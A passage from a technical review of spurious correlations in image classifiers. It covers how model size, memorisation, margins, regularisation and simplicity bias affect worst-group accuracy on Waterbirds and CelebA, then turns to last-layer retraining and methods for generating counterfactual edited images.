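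Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4 percent accuracy on its worst subgroup, while networks that fit the whole training set fell below 40 percent. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the best worst-group accuracy, 73.4 percent, and no model that fit the whole training set exceeded 57.6 percent. The large CelebA networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but were least accurate on new photographs of blond men.

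Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that memorise as few points as possible. With the earlier figures of 80 and 95 percent, a model that follows the attribute has 50 exceptions to memorise out of 1,000 images, compared with 200 for a model that follows the core feature. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst subgroup when majority and minority subgroups were equal in size, or when the attribute was a noisy enough signal compared with the core feature. The formal theorem is narrower, because it requires the majority subgroups to make up at least 99.95 percent of the data, compared with 95 percent in Waterbirds.

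Memorisation can also keep a classifier from using a perfect core feature. In the two-number example with one minority training image, suppose that image has a distinctive detail, such as an odd branch, recorded as a third number that is 4 for this image and 0 for all others. The maximum-margin weights change from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The training image has a margin of $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 + \tfrac43 = 1$ because of the branch, but a new minority image without the branch has a margin of $-\tfrac13$.

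*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in a larger simulation. Without noise specific to each example, the model first used the attribute and then shifted to the core feature. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples and kept using the attribute. To counter this, the researchers train auxiliary networks on halves of the data and give more influence to images that a network misclassifies when it hasn't trained on them. Without subgroup labels, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1 percent on Waterbirds and 89.9 percent on CelebA, compared with 66.4 and 54.3 percent for ERM.

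*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports some direct evidence of memorisation in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three of the channels that most affected the loss on a given subgroup changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points on minority subgroups, but by no more than 2.2 points on majority subgroups. However, the network correctly classified only 48 percent of the training images of landbirds on water and 70 percent of those of waterbirds on land, so memorisation can't be the whole reason for its errors on new minority images.

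### Discarding data and adding weight

Giving minority images extra weight may achieve little if a model can fit every training image. Each image imposes the same maximum-margin constraint whatever its weight, so a linear model ends up at the same classifier with or without reweighting. Discarding majority images, however, removes constraints. In the example with 1,000 images, keeping the 50 minority images and only 50 majority images leaves a set in which the attribute gives the wrong label for 50 images and the core feature for about 20. Edited copies of majority images would add constraints, which is part of the appeal of a consistency penalty.

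Sagawa and colleagues tested this by cutting every subgroup to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining images reached 88.9 percent accuracy on average and 84.9 percent on its worst subgroup. The best small network trained with reweighting on all the data averaged 88.7 percent, but reached only 74.4 percent on its worst subgroup.

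*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on extreme values. With a single feature, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. The highest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.9 on average, and the highest of 100 draws is about 2.5. A class with 10,000 examples therefore pushes the boundary about 0.7 toward a class with 100. Discarding the larger class's extra examples removes this shift. Discarding data makes no difference when the data are uniformly distributed, because even a modest sample nearly reaches the distribution's fixed maximum. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal subgroups within balanced classes.

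Reweighting can work if training stops early. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), the best reweighted CelebA model stopped training after three epochs. By then it had trained on only 44 percent of the majority examples, in effect discarding the rest.

Discarding data to balance the classes can lower worst-group accuracy when developers don't know the subgroups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, equalised the classes in Waterbirds by removing landbirds at random. This would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. The same procedure helped on CelebA, where the rare subgroup, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so loses no images. Giving the smaller class more weight, instead of removing images, made worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapse during long training.

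Later studies also complicate the finding about model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models did not hurt worst-group performance under plain ERM, and that larger pretrained models did better on the worst subgroup of Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues found that size generally helps pretrained networks if the classes are suitably balanced. But *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared image-text models that differed only in size and found that the larger ones gained an average of 2.6 percent in ImageNet accuracy but lost an average of 4.2 percent in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset with several spurious attributes. Size seems to be a poor guide to how much a model relies on spurious features unless the training method and dataset are also known.

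### Margin control

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem is the tendency toward maximum margins rather than model size. They simulated 1,000 training examples with 300 features. One was a perfect core feature, another was an attribute that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time and had ten times the scale, and the other 298 were noise. A linear model classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40 percent on a test set in which the attribute agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time.

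This model had fewer parameters than training examples, so it wasn't overparameterised in the usual sense and couldn't memorise the whole training set. It could still memorise the minority examples, and this was part of the mechanism. Puli and colleagues' theorem requires the number of features to be large compared with the number of minority examples, and here there were 298 noise features and about 100 minority examples.

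Puli and colleagues also criticise the earlier accounts. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the model gives the attribute some weight, but Puli and colleagues give an example in which such a model still has 100 percent test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is imperfect, so even the predictor with the lowest average error would use the attribute.

Puli and colleagues instead propose making the margins equal. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every image the same margin, whereas one that relies on the attribute tends to have larger margins on majority images. In their simulation, when there are more examples than features, any classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples must use only the core feature.

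They tested four "margin control" losses, which fall as the margin grows to some threshold and then rise. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed earlier for other reasons, adds a multiple of the squared score to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SD}} = \ell + \lambda\, f(x)^2$$

Marg-log adds a multiple of $\log(1 + f(x)^2)$ instead. σ-stitch reverses the ordinary loss beyond a chosen margin, and σ-damp shrinks large margins before computing the loss. The table compares them with ERM and with two methods that guess the subgroups from a first network's predictions. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the likely minority images, and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains a second network to represent images of the same class similarly across the guessed subgroups.

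| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned with subgroup labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with subgroup labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 60.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
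| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 |

All four losses beat ERM in every column. The lead is clearest on CelebA without subgroup labels, where it ranges from 13 to 19 points. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and all are well below the roughly 90 percent that Group DRO can reach with subgroup labels for every training image.

The ERM baseline's worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on tuning. On CelebA, it varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and the penalty on large parameters. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both stop the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to lower reliance on spurious features.

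The equal-margin theorem doesn't extend to models with more features than examples. In the example with the odd branch, the weights $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ give every training image a margin of exactly 1 and still use the attribute. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions aren't unique in such cases. The networks in their image experiments were all overparameterised, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the support for margin control there comes from the measured gains.

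### Regularisation and simple features

In these examples the classifier relies on the attribute partly because of its scale, since a feature with twice the scale needs half the weight to supply the same margin. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that maximum-margin training favours the directions in which the data vary most. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. When Holstege and colleagues whitened the output of a trained network before fitting a new linear classifier, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 points. They also show that a maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, which discourages unequal margins. Whitening can help only if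 the spurious feature is one of the high-variance directions, and it brought no significant gain on MultiNLI, a text dataset in which the spurious feature is the presence of negation words.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses how reliance on spurious features depends on regularisation, the penalty on large weights. It studies linear regression with squared error, where the label depends only on the core features plus noise. The paper measures reliance by replacing an image's core features with those of an unrelated image and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance that remains must come from the spurious features.

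With more examples than features and no penalty, the expected reliance on the spurious attribute is zero. A penalty on the weights creates reliance because spreading weight over correlated features makes the penalty smaller. Suppose a core feature and an attribute each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights are $(1, 0)$. With a penalty of $0.1\,\|w\|^2$, they are about $(0.73, 0.23)$. With a penalty of $10\,\|w\|^2$, both weights are below 0.1, so reliance falls again, but the model's outputs also become too small to be useful.

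Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data would therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli's bounds also allow more reliance when the spurious features are "simple", meaning that most of their variation lies in a few directions. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, whitening the backgrounds lowered reliance but raised the test error.

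Zero reliance without a penalty is consistent with Puli and colleagues' simulation, which also had more examples than features, because the loss is different. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$ equals $(y f(x) - 1)^2$, so minimizing it pushes every margin toward exactly 1, which is itself a form of margin control.

Overparameterisation brings back reliance on the spurious feature, even with squared error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model with random features makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty, even when the wide model is trained without one. The size of the regression's penalty depends on the wide model's nonlinearity. In one simulation without an explicit penalty, reliance was clearly positive for tanh, a common nonlinear function, and close to zero for a nearly linear one.

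The link between penalties and reliance may also explain why, in the 2019 Group DRO experiments on Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large parameters lowered accuracy on the worst subgroup under ERM but raised it under Group DRO. Once that penalty prevents the network from memorising the minority images, relying on the attribute greatly increases the worst-subgroup loss that Group DRO minimises, but only slightly increases the average loss that ERM minimises.

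## Which feature the network learns first, and what it retains

Unlike the linear models in the previous section, which are given their features as numbers, a neural network has to learn its features from pixels, and some take longer to learn than others. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step, tends to fit simple patterns first. This is called simplicity bias. Once a simple pattern gives the right answer on most training images, little gradient remains for learning a harder one.

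The slowdown follows from the negative-logarithm loss, which makes an image's pull on the next training step proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. This probability starts near 0.5 for every image. Suppose that the background matches the class in 95 percent of images, and that the network has learned only the background and is 95 percent confident in the class it indicates. Each majority image's pull has then fallen to 0.05, and each minority image's pull has risen to 0.95. The average pull toward the core feature is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, or 19 percent of its initial value.

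In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the general factor, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the minority's share of the data. The factor is about 4 percent when the minority share is 1 percent, and zero when there are no minority images. The derivation assumes that one part of the network already predicts as well as possible from the spurious feature, while the rest still outputs values near zero.

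### Early evidence for simplicity bias

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple example with points in a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several kinds of regularisation did not bring back the curved boundary.

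Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. They stacked images in pairs, with a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits across test images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

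Stacked images differ greatly from ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used such semi-synthetic data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

Waterbirds is also partly synthetic, but its birds and backgrounds both come from real photographs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trained a ResNet-50 on it and, every few epochs, recorded the network's average logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background logits settled much faster than the bird logits. In this subgroup the bird and background indicate the same class, so the curves show which one the network fits sooner but not which one it relies on when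 they indicate different classes.

According to the paper's theorem for an idealised network, if the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core feature, then for an initial period the expected loss is below $\ln 2$ (the loss from giving both classes equal probability) on every majority image and above it on every minority image. With a 95 percent majority, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature.

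### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a nonlinear network from its random starting weights to its final accuracy on each subgroup. Each input is a list of $d$ coordinates, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two coordinates differ and $-1$ when they agree. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither coordinate carries any information about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The rest are noise.

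The network has two layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's score is the average of the neurons' outputs. Every training step uses a new batch of examples, so memorisation does not affect the result.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate $\eta$:

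- **Phase Ia** is very short, about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps. At the start, some neurons have a spurious weight whose sign is opposite to that of their output weight, so they push against the class that the third coordinate indicates. By the end of the phase, the signs agree in every neuron.
- **Phase Ib** takes about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. The spurious weights now grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar proportional rate, but each step also adds a fixed amount, which is smaller for the signal by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The spurious weights therefore get a large head start, and by the end of the phase the network predicts $x_3$ on almost every input.
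- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins and so contribute little gradient. Growth of the spurious weights slows, and growth of the signal weights becomes exponentially small.

In Phase II, each step changes a neuron's spurious weight $w$ by approximately

$$\Delta w \approx \eta\, w\,(1 - \lambda - \psi)$$

where $\psi$ is the probability that the network gives to the class indicated by the third coordinate. The weight keeps growing as long as this confidence is below $1-\lambda$, the rate at which the coordinate is actually right.

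At the end of Phase II, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

As the dimension grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Training takes at most about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. An earlier analysis showed that the same kind of network can learn XOR in that many steps when the third coordinate is uninformative.

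The accompanying simulation used 100 dimensions, a minority share of 0.1, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. Some spurious weights first moved to zero and bounced back, as expected in Phase Ia. They then grew exponentially and levelled off, while the signal weights stayed far smaller.

### When the minority share is fixed

The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority share must shrink toward zero as the dimension grows. The first two phases do not need this condition, but Phase II does because the network's confidence in the third coordinate keeps rising, and the spurious weights stop growing if that confidence reaches $1-\lambda$. For 100 dimensions, $1/\log d$ is about 0.22, so the simulated share of 0.1 is below the threshold, but not far below it.

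If $\lambda$ is constant, the spurious weights can overshoot this point and then shrink, which allows the signal to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with larger minority shares. Several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly. The neurons had split into two subnetworks, one for the signal and one for the spurious feature.

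The theory for this case is preliminary, since it covers a single idealised neuron. If the neuron starts with its spurious weight at equilibrium and a small signal weight $s_0$, the signal overtakes the spurious feature at time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $s_0 = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the signal takes about 370 steps to catch up when the minority share is 5 percent, 1,200 when it is 1 percent and 8,100 when it is 0.1 percent. A fixed minority share would thus delay the core feature without blocking it, though a developer who stopped training early might not see the difference.

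Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with harder functions. In their main example, the core feature was the product of ten coordinates and the spurious feature was the product of four. With unlimited fresh data, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature matched it 99 percent of the time. When data was limited, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance.

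They also found that the network does not always learn the spurious feature first. When both features had a step-by-step structure, so that learning one part helped with the next, the network learned them at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which use the mistakes of a network early in training to guess which images belong to the minority. On these data and on a difficult set of stacked images, the overlap between the guessed and true minorities (intersection over union) never reached 0.5, and giving extra weight to the guessed minority did not improve worst-group accuracy.

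### Early cue reliability

If a network relies on the simple feature because it learns that feature first, making the feature unreliable early in training might prevent the problem. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding textures to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one texture for each of the ten classes, and varying how often the texture matched the photograph's class. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on these images, then fine-tuned both on images in which texture was highly predictive of class. The table shows average accuracy on conflict images, where the texture belongs to a different class from the photograph.

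| Early images with matching texture (%) | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | After 1 epoch (%) | After 48 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (chance) | 30.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 24.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 75 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Unreliable textures helped at first, but one epoch of fine-tuning removed most of the benefit. After 48 epochs, every network chose the texture's class on every conflict image. Degrading the early images while leaving the texture perfectly predictive did not help.

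The benefit lasted a little better on simpler images. On a handwritten-digit task, a small convolutional network scored 63.3 percent on conflict images after one epoch of fine-tuning if the early textures had matched 25 percent of the time, compared with 3.2 percent if they had always matched. However, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a developer has to keep the cue unreliable throughout training.

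Park and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on seven fixed representations of the CIFAR-10 images, from raw pixels to the outputs of large pretrained networks. Average accuracy on conflict images was 56.9 percent when the texture matched at chance level and 11.4 percent when it always matched. The representations were identical in the two cases, so the difference comes from the linear classifier alone.

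### Deep feature reweighting

A network can learn a core feature without using it much. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. If a bird classifier's extractor captures both the bird and the background, the last layer may still give the background too much weight.

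In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for this in Waterbirds networks by replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks with ERM on four versions of the data. The table shows accuracy on the worst subgroup.

| Training images | Ordinary test images (%) | Birds on grey (%) |
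|---|---|---|
| Background matches class in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches class in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches class in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any minority images recognised birds on grey about as well as the others. But the network in the last row, which never saw a background during training, also did poorly on ordinary images, so a classifier must learn to ignore the background as well as recognise the bird.

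Deep feature reweighting (DFR) tries to teach it this by changing only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the feature extractor fixed.
3. Take held-out images with subgroup labels, keep all those from the smallest subgroup, and sample equally many from each of the others.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the extracted features, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
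5. Repeat with ten random balanced samples and average the resulting weights.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. DFR requires images from every subgroup, so it can't be applied in this form to ISIC, where one subgroup is empty.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses DFR to test whether Group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8 to 91.1 percent, while Group DRO's went from 90.6 to 90.0 percent. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed to protect the worst subgroup beat ERM by more than one or two points once each network had a new last layer. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come from how it weights the features.

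Qiu and colleagues explain why ERM leaves weight on the spurious feature even after learning the core feature. Let the core feature contribute $\gamma_c$ to the score of the correct class. The spurious feature adds $\gamma_s$ on majority images and subtracts it on minority images. With $\psi$ now denoting the function that converts a score into a probability, the average loss is proportional to

$$-(1-\lambda)\log \psi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - \lambda \log \psi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

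With a minority share of 5 percent, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is 2.9 when the core feature contributes nothing and about 1.5 when it contributes 5. With $\gamma_s$ at 1.5, a clearly visible bird on the wrong background scores $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, so the network classifies it correctly. If the bird is half-hidden and its core feature contributes only 1, the score falls to $-0.5$ and the network misclassifies it. On balanced data, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is zero, which is why retraining on balanced images helps.

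The extractor usually keeps the spurious feature too. Qiu and colleagues found that the feature remained easy to decode after long training if the correlation was strong, and faded only when the majority share was around 60 percent. Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent trend for backgrounds in Waterbirds, but in CelebA, sex became harder to decode from many networks as they trained. DFR therefore mostly leaves the attribute information in the features and reduces its influence on the prediction.

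### The limits of last-layer retraining

Waterbirds is weaker evidence about ERM than it seems, because much of a network's ability to recognize birds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network whose feature extractor had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 56 percent after DFR. CelebA is stronger evidence, since a network trained from random weights reached 86 percent after DFR, compared with 88 percent for a pretrained one.

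Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on stacked images. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the core feature in the bottom half was a digit (seven or nine), a garment (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). When the top half matched the class in 95 or 99 percent of images, a linear classifier trained on the network's features recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the match was perfect, the original networks had zero accuracy on their worst subgroup. A linear classifier trained on their features still recovered the digits and garments well, but not the vehicles.

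*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tests a harder version, in which each digit appeared with two of four photograph classes, one vehicle and one animal. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. The network could therefore use the digit to tell a car from a truck, but it needed the photograph to tell a vehicle from an animal. On test images where any digit could appear with any class, it told vehicles from animals 96.8 percent of the time but identified the exact class only 49.2 percent of the time. DFR raised exact-class accuracy to 68.1 percent, still well below the 87.8 percent for a network trained on the photographs alone. This is what gradient starvation predicts, since the network learned well only the distinction it could not make from the digit.

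Last-layer retraining is also limited on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet network on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The network classified them by shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 percent.

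### Suppressed or merely outweighed

The XOR theorem and the decoding experiments appear to conflict. In the theorem, the signal weights stay close to their tiny initial size, so a new last layer could probably extract little of the signal. In most of the experiments, the network has already learned the core feature, and the last layer only needs to give it more weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the separate subnetworks in their simulations justify DFR's assumption. But those subnetworks appeared with larger, fixed minority shares, which the theorem does not cover.

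The minority share may account for much of the difference. It is 5 percent in Waterbirds and 1 or 5 percent in the stacked images where decoding succeeded, and at a fixed share the single-neuron formula predicts a delay rather than permanent suppression. The difficulty of the core feature also matters. Sevens differ from nines in many individual pixels, so training can start learning the difference from the first step, whereas the XOR label is unrelated to either of its coordinates alone. That may be why retraining recovered digits even after a perfect correlation but failed on cars and trucks. Pretraining helps by supplying core features before the spurious correlation can interfere.

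If this explanation is right, DFR should repair networks trained from random weights less well as the minority share shrinks, and this decline should start at a larger minority share when the core feature is more difficult. The stacked-image results fit this prediction at a few points, but there is still no proof for a full network with a constant minority share.

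## What a counterfactual edit is and how edited images are made

ISIC has no images of malignant lesions beside a bandage. Editing can supply this subgroup if the generator (the model or procedure that makes the edited images) can add a bandage without altering the lesion.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual image"

A counterfactual edit changes an attribute that someone has decided shouldn't matter. If that attribute is the background, a generator might replace the lake behind a gull with a forest. The definition doesn't involve a classifier, so the same pair of original and edited images can test or train any classifier.

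Many papers use "counterfactual" to mean a counterfactual explanation, which is a small, meaningful change to an image that makes a trained classifier choose another class. *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (2021) finds such a change by minimising the sum of two losses, one that rewards flipping the decision and one that penalises distance from the original image. Delzer and Bender add that the result should still look like real data. Otherwise the search may return an adversarial example, in which barely visible noise flips the decision.

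The search can change any part of the image, so its result is evidence of what the classifier uses. For a skin classifier, it might darken the lesion or add a bandage. Only adding the bandage would be a valid counterfactual edit, because darkening the lesion may change the correct diagnosis. However, adding a bandage explains a decision only if the classifier relies on bandages. Some researchers also retrain classifiers on images edited to flip the classifiers' decisions, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

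### Requirements for a valid edit

When an edit moves a gull from water to land, the new background must be recognisably land, the bird must still be a waterbird, and the picture must not show signs of editing. Everything else must stay the same except direct effects of the background, such as the gull's reflection, which should disappear.

Each kind of failure causes a different problem. If the background hardly changes, comparing the two images reveals little about the classifier. If the gull becomes a songbird, the classifier should change its answer, and training it to keep the same answer would teach it to ignore the bird. If the gull also becomes larger, any change in the output could be due to its size. If edited pictures have a distinctive texture, a network could learn to ignore backgrounds only in pictures with that texture.

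Goel and colleagues describe the ideal result as a coupled set, which contains one image from each subgroup of a class. The images share all their class features and differ only in subgroup features. For a gull, the set would be the images $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ from the definition of counterfactual invariance, and the generator usually has to create one of them.

The formal definition also requires all members of a coupled set to be equally probable. The Waterbirds training set doesn't meet this requirement, because few of its waterbirds are on land. Goel and colleagues intend the requirement for a test distribution in which the subgroups are equally common. Even then, it is a strong assumption for natural photographs, since an albatross is less likely to be photographed in a bamboo forest than over the open sea.

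### Replacing the background

If the attribute occupies its own part of the picture, the generator can leave the object alone. Yadav and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, receives the image and its class name and draws a box around the bird.
2. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) marks the pixels inside the box that belong to the bird.
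3. Inverting this mask selects the background.
4. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model, fills the selected area with new content that matches a prompt such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest".

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Inpainting uses this process to fill in a selected area of an image. Yadav and colleagues made four variants of each training image. Each variant keeps its source image's class label and gets its background label from the prompt.

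This procedure preserves the class well because the bird's pixels stay in place, but it depends on an accurate mask. A mask that misses the beak lets the inpainting model paint over a core feature, and a mask that is too large leaves a rim of water around the bird. The model could also paint a second bird into the new scene. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the quality and diversity of the variants, and they leave quality filtering to future work.

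The method is unsuitable for attributes such as sex or age, which affect many parts of a face or an X-ray at once.

### Translating between subgroups

Goel and colleagues instead use CycleGAN to learn the edit from the subgroups themselves. CycleGAN trains two translator networks. For waterbirds, $G$ turns pictures with water backgrounds into pictures with land backgrounds, and $F$ does the reverse. Two discriminator networks, one for each background, learn to distinguish real pictures from translated ones.

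For a picture $a$ of a waterbird on water, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}\big(G(a)\big) + 10\,\|F(G(a)) - a\|_1 + \|F(a) - a\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and the weights are those for Waterbirds. The first term is high when the discriminator recognises $G(a)$ as a translation. The second is the cycle loss, which is high when translating to land and back fails to restore the picture. The third is the identity loss, which discourages $F$ from changing a picture that is already on water. Pictures on land have the corresponding terms.

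Training does not need matched pairs, such as photographs of the same gull on a lake and in a forest. The discriminator only scores whether $G(a)$ looks like a typical picture on land, so unrelated land pictures are enough. With the discriminator alone, $G$ could ignore its input and return any convincing land picture. The cycle loss discourages this because $F$ could not recover $a$ from an unrelated picture.

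The cycle loss does not guarantee a correct edit, though. If $G$ turned each albatross into a particular gull and $F$ turned that gull back into the same albatross, the cycle loss would be zero. This translation would also score better with the discriminator if most waterbirds on land were gulls.

Goel and colleagues train separate translators for each class. The waterbird translator is trained on one set of images of waterbirds on water and another of waterbirds on land, so it can't mistakenly learn that land goes with landbirds. It can still learn other differences between the two sets, such as species or size.

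The researchers trained each Waterbirds translator on only 56 or 184 images from each subgroup, depending on the class. On CelebA, with 1,000 images from each subgroup, training was unstable, and they chose the best version by looking at samples. For ISIC, they used 100 benign images with bandages and 100 without. They could not train a translator for malignant lesions because there were no real images of malignant lesions with bandages to train the discriminator. To test their classifier on such images, they pasted bandages onto images of malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did.

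### Causal generators

A causal generator treats an image as a function $x = g(z, u)$ of its recorded attributes $z$ and hidden factors $u$, which stand for everything about the image that the attributes don't record. Editing follows a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Suppose, for example, that the volume $v$ of the fluid-filled cavities in a person's brain, in millilitres, is half the person's age $a$ plus a personal factor $u$, so $v = 0.5a + u$. A 60-year-old has a volume of 40 ml. The first step, abduction, is to infer the personal factor, $u = 40 - 0.5 \times 60 = 10$. The second, action, is to set the age to 80. The third, prediction, is to compute the new volume with the same personal factor, $v = 0.5 \times 80 + 10 = 50$ ml.

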